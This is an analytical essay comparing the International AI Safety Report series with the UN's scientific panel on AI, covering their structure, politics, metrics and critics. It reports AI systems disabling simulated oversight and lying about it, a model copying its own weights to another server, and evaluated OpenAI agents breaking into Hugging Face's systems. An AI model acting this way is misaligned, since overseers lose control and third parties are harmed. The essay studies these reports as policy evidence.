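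The International AI Safety Report named three conditions for loss of control: an AI system would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. On capabilities, the report said that models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to a new server. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they lost track of long tasks. The report concluded that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control.

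The statement of disagreement also changed. The 2026 edition has two groups where the interim report had three: experts who consider loss of control implausible, and experts who consider it likely enough to merit attention because it would be so severe. The second group now includes those who simply thought it likely. The new wording is more explicit about the stakes, since it mentions extinction as a risk that some experts take seriously. But it is less informative about probability, because it puts someone who estimates the risk at 2% in the same group as someone who estimates it at 60%.

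Bengio's report treats the dispute fairly in the sense that it presents both sides, with references for each, and explains what they disagree about. It does not show a minister how many experts are on each side, a gap one would expect in a series without the IPCC's graded terms for likelihood and confidence.

The three conditions reappeared in September 2026, seven months after the second edition, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The paper concerns AI agents that, while OpenAI was evaluating them, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that all three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

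### How quickly the figures date

One measure in the reports is the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a human professional needs to complete it.

According to the UK government's October 2025 update, the task length at a 50% success rate had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues also put it at just over two hours. At an 80% success rate, the length was between 25 and 30 minutes. Both figures describe leading systems of the same period, so a reader who compared two hours in one document with half an hour in another would wrongly conclude that performance had declined.

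The second edition was therefore no more current on this point than an update four months older. It covered evidence published before December 2025 and reported that task lengths had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a task length of two hours in October 2025 would grow to roughly eight hours by December 2026, or to about 18 at the faster pace of the preceding year. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This supports the trend, but "often" is not a measured success rate and can't be compared directly with the earlier two-hour figure.

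The forecasts went out of date even faster. Bengio and colleagues reported that experts gave even odds of AI solving 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a demanding mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd found that models had reached 94% on the benchmark by September 2026. The forecasts and the 94% score may not cover exactly the same problems, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

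The series is not slow by the standards of scientific assessment, since an IPCC cycle takes years. But no committee could have kept these numbers current for long, so governments should treat the capability figures in any edition as a minimum. The explanations of how risks arise stay useful for longer, as the UN panel's use of the three conditions suggests.

### The American refusal

The United States had a nominee on the panel advising Bengio and colleagues from the start until at least July 2025, but it was not on the panel's list in February 2026. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

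The US government gave no public reason at the time, and the Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked for one. The government may have objected to the content, or it may have been avoiding international commitments in general. The second explanation is plausible because the US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, but the timing does not prove it. Unlike the interim report, the 2026 edition has no section for differing views.

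The refusal did not stop publication, because the chair does not need any government's approval. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations on the panel, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD. The report lost the name of the US government, which has the most power over the leading American companies, but those companies still reviewed it, and researchers from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped to write it or advised on it.

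Signing would have committed the United States to very little, because panel members only advise and the report does not speak for their governments. If the United States would not sign even that, it is unlikely that it would have approved a summary line by line, as the IPCC's procedure requires. Under that procedure, this edition might have come out much later or contained much less.

### Criticism and use

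In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full edition, Roel Dobbe calls the report's conclusions comprehensive and informative but objects that it deals mainly with technical ways of reducing risk. Dobbe writes from the field of system safety, which studies how accidents arise from the interaction of machines, people and organisations. He argues that reliability is not the same as safety. A model that gives consistent answers can still do harm if a hospital uses it for the wrong purpose.

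The later publications partly address his criticism. The UK government's November update devotes one of its two main parts to institutions, including transparency rules and risk management procedures. The 2026 edition has sections on institutional obstacles and on how societies can absorb and recover from harm, and it lists Dobbe among its informal reviewers. But the narrower scope goes against what Seoighe asked for in 2024. Bias and privacy are at least as much social questions as technical ones, and whether it was wise to drop them depends on how well the UN panel covers them.

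Governments have welcomed the reports, but there is less evidence that they act on them. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 edition that it should help policymakers and others to shape national strategies. His British counterpart, Kanishka Narayan, called it an essential tool. This praise is weak evidence of influence, because ministers tend to praise reports they sponsor or launch. The rise in company safety frameworks doesn't show influence either, because the writers record the trend without claiming to have caused it. The UN panel's use of the three conditions is better evidence, although Bengio chairs the reports and co-chairs the panel, and may have brought the idea with him. He summed up the situation as "the ball is in policymakers' hands" in the headline of Transformer's launch interview, *Yoshua Bengio*.

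Britain was supposed to provide the secretariat only until countries agreed on a long-term host. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff for the 2026 edition worked at the UK AI Security Institute and the other five at Bengio's institute, Mila. The British government holds the copyright. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced neither a new host nor a third edition in its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). More than two years after Bletchley, the series still depended on the British government's willingness to keep commissioning it.

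## The United Nations panel of 2025

While Bengio's reports still depended on Britain, the United Nations set up a panel that looks much more like the one Sunak had described. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from 37 countries and must publish a report on the evidence every year.

The panel does not seem to have come from Sunak's speech. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, announced his High-Level Advisory Body on AI the same day, so the speech can hardly have prompted it. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, the advisers' proposals included an international panel to supply impartial scientific knowledge. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended the panel alongside a global dialogue open to every country. Governments adopted both in September 2024 in the Global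 Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and the General Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel traces the panel's origins through these steps and does not mention Sunak or Bletchley.

### What the resolution set up

The UN General Assembly's four-page resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires the panel to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, without prescribing policy or covering military uses. Besides the annual report, the panel may issue thematic briefs when it considers them necessary. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In March 2026 they chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace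 Prize laureate.

The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 names, and the General Assembly appoints them. He must weigh expertise, geography and gender balance, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. The first call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office had reviewed the candidates.

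The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026. The second, in New York in 2027, could matter more because its co-chairs must hold talks among governments on priorities for international AI governance. Bengio's reports have been prepared for summits, but have had no fixed place in negotiations among all UN members.

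The panel is less secure than the FAQ's description of it as a "standing" mechanism suggests. The resolution lets the General Assembly reconsider the panel's terms at a review of the Compact in 2027, more than a year before the first members' terms of office end. The resolution also provides no new money, so the secretariat has to work within existing UN resources. Donors may make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund funded or otherwise supported the first report. The Carnegie group had wanted more stable funding than this.

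### The vote on the members

The United States let the resolution pass by consensus in August 2025, although it demanded a vote the same day on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In February 2026 it demanded a vote on the panel's members. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The Republic, a newspaper in Indiana, reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

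The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American delegate as calling the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technology. According to the Philippine news site Inquirer Plus, the United States also said it would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection was not transparent.

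The complaint about authority is weak because the panel can't regulate anything. The complaint about transparency is stronger. The UN published its criteria and the number of applicants, but UN bodies screened the applicants, and governments voted on the list as a whole. The United States had also just declined to back the second edition of Bengio's report, which suggests that its objection goes beyond the UN. Even so, the panel includes two American, two Chinese and two German experts.

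### Membership, scope and control of the text

| | IPCC | Bengio's 2026 report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 195 governments, with volunteer scientists as authors | Writers whom the chair appoints, and advisers whom 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints from the Secretary-General's list |
| Scope | Climate science, impacts and cutting emissions | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
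| Control of the text | Governments, which approve the summary line by line | The chair | The 40 members |

The UN panel is closer to the IPCC in institutional structure than Bengio's report is, since it belongs to the UN and answers to the General Assembly. But governments have less say over its text than over Bengio's. His advisers see drafts and may add a dissenting footnote. Governments at the UN can only give the co-chairs their views, at General Assembly meetings held up to twice a year.

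Governments argued over this in the negotiations. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes that those countries wanted some government guidance of the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, suggested a compromise: an "AI Advisory Council" would review the annual report before publication. The resolution includes no such review. The UN does not review or approve the findings either, and the three UN University staff who help with drafting take their instructions on content from the panel.

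The resolution also does not specify how the panel should make its own rules. In the IPCC and the similar body for biodiversity, a plenary of governments decides them. Britain's delegate noticed the gap in February and urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. The account of working methods in the panel's first report gives the number of meetings but little detail on any of these three subjects. According to a disclaimer, the text represents "a broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. It does not identify the disputed points or the members who disputed them.

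Oweke found wide agreement among governments that technology companies should not influence the panel. He doubts that governments have achieved this, because four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Bengio had excluded company representatives from writing the interim report. The UN's limit of two members per employer stops any one firm from dominating the panel but still allows company employees to serve on it.

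### The preliminary report

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It wrote the report in about three months, meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The panel's central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with what AI can do. One 18-page chapter covers seven subjects, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety, so most of them get only two or three pages.

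The report is most useful on matters that the Bengio report treats as secondary. It covers in detail who controls AI, and estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%. It also explains why good technology is not enough. An AI system has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but it prevented blindness only in combination with an existing network of clinics that could treat patients.

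A classroom experiment in Türkiye, with nearly a thousand secondary school students, supports a similar point. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, and those whose chatbot gave guided hints did 127% better. But when researchers tested them later, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, a harm that the guided hints reduced.

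The report shows signs of haste. The executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, while the chapter on the economy puts the figure at roughly 60% since 1940 and specifies that it is for the United States. More seriously, the report compares American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, whose employment fell by about 15% relative to others, with Danish data that show almost no effect, and treats the gap as evidence that national institutions change what AI does to jobs. But the two countries may differ much less than the panel implies, because the American figure covers only young workers in certain jobs, and Bengio's 2026 report cites a separate American study that found no effect on overall employment.

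The preliminary report only partly makes up for the subjects that Bengio dropped from his second edition. It covers bias and the environment briefly, and the panel plans a separate brief on the environment. It has little on copyright, and Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complains that it mentions copyright claims only as an obstacle to building AI. The next annual report could fill some of these gaps. It is due for the Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

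### A brief within three months

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the incident on 21 September, less than three months after the activity ended. According to its page *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel used disclosures by both companies, wider research and an independent investigation by METR, which tests AI models.

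No IPCC report could appear so quickly. Bengio's series also includes updates between editions, but the two published in 2025 each surveyed months of developments, not a single event. Publishing this quickly has drawbacks, however. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

The brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt. It also gives a good reason to have an international panel, which is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and it makes no recommendations. The timing helped it reach governments, since leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Two days later Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI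 and international security.

### Do the two series duplicate each other?

The panel's preliminary report cites Bengio's 2026 report for several claims about capabilities and safety testing, and borrows its term "evidence dilemma". It lists Bengio's report twice in the references, as if it were two works. In its FAQ, the UN says that the panel fills a gap "no existing body currently addresses" and contrasts it with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". That contrast is unfair to Bengio's series, which had already produced two full editions and two updates.

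Bengio planned for his report to cover emerging risks while the UN panel took the wider view. The preliminary report broadly follows that division, but the first brief does not. In July the panel had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects, but it began with loss of control, which is at the centre of the Bengio report. This was a reasonable choice given what had happened at OpenAI, but if later briefs also overlap with the Bengio report, the two series will compete for the same experts and readers.

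Some repetition between the two series is useful because governments outside the main discussions of AI governance may find the same evidence easier to accept from a panel that the General Assembly appointed. Only 29 countries nominate advisers to Bengio, and the preliminary report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in those discussions. Agreement between the two series is not independent confirmation, though, because Bengio leads both and one cites the other.

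### Criticism of the wording and of the members' ties

Salvaggio objects to how the preliminary report describes AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". Later definitions dropped the phrase, and the panel's definition refers to systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning designers. He makes the same objection to the report's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning that they flatter users. In his account, companies trained the chatbots in a way that encouraged flattery, and executives released them. He points out that the report says, in one line, that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm.

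He is right about the definition, and wording of this kind could easily end up in laws. But he goes too far when he says that the people responsible are "effectively absent" from the report. The report says that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release, that they largely design their own safety tests, and that the public therefore has to rely on their goodwill.

The September brief contains something like a reply, although the panel does not present it as one. The panel says that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) found this insufficient in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They quote a later passage in which agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit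 of their group. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and that the panel should have focused on the company's liability instead of technical repairs to the model.

A company can be at fault for poor security and also have trained a system that behaves in ways it did not intend, so governments do not have to choose between these two problems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said in its press release that the immediate lesson was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", which is a criticism of people rather than a model. The brief also discusses civil liability and the difficulty of proving causation and deciding what counts as reasonable care. Tucker and colleagues can fairly ask for more on this, but the panel's mandate does not let it tell governments to make companies liable.

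Criticism of the panel's independence is harder to answer. In July, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argued that the panel had not made clear what it meant by independence or how it had secured it. Then, four days after the brief came out, Ahmed's investigation for Byline Times, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (2026), reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN acknowledged "conflicts".

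A tie to a donor does not show that anyone changed the brief's text, which was hardly flattering to OpenAI. The UN's general safeguard is to require members to declare financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and to keep the declarations up to date. The resolution requires the UN to publish donors' contributions but not members' declarations.
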